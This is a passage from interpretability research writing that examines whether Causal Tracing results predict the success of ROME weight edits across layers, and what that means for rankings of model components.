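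Tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

However, ROME scored above 96 percent on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success to predict, and much of that 94.7 percent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues do report the same result for other editing methods, measures and models. They also tried editing tasks that were more like tracing. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt, which is nearly what tracing itself does. Even then, always choosing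 an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

To explain the editing result, Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in a feed-forward block is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the block's weights. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route, whether or not the block held the fact. If this explanation is right, the editing result is only weak evidence against Causal Tracing, which Hase and colleagues still consider a reasonable way to study where facts are stored.

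The same reasoning weakens a common argument for a census, that steering or editing its top components changed the behaviour. The argument is incomplete without a comparison with low-scoring components. A developer using the map to decide where to retrain a model also needs that comparison, because the best place to change a behaviour may be one the census ranked near the bottom.
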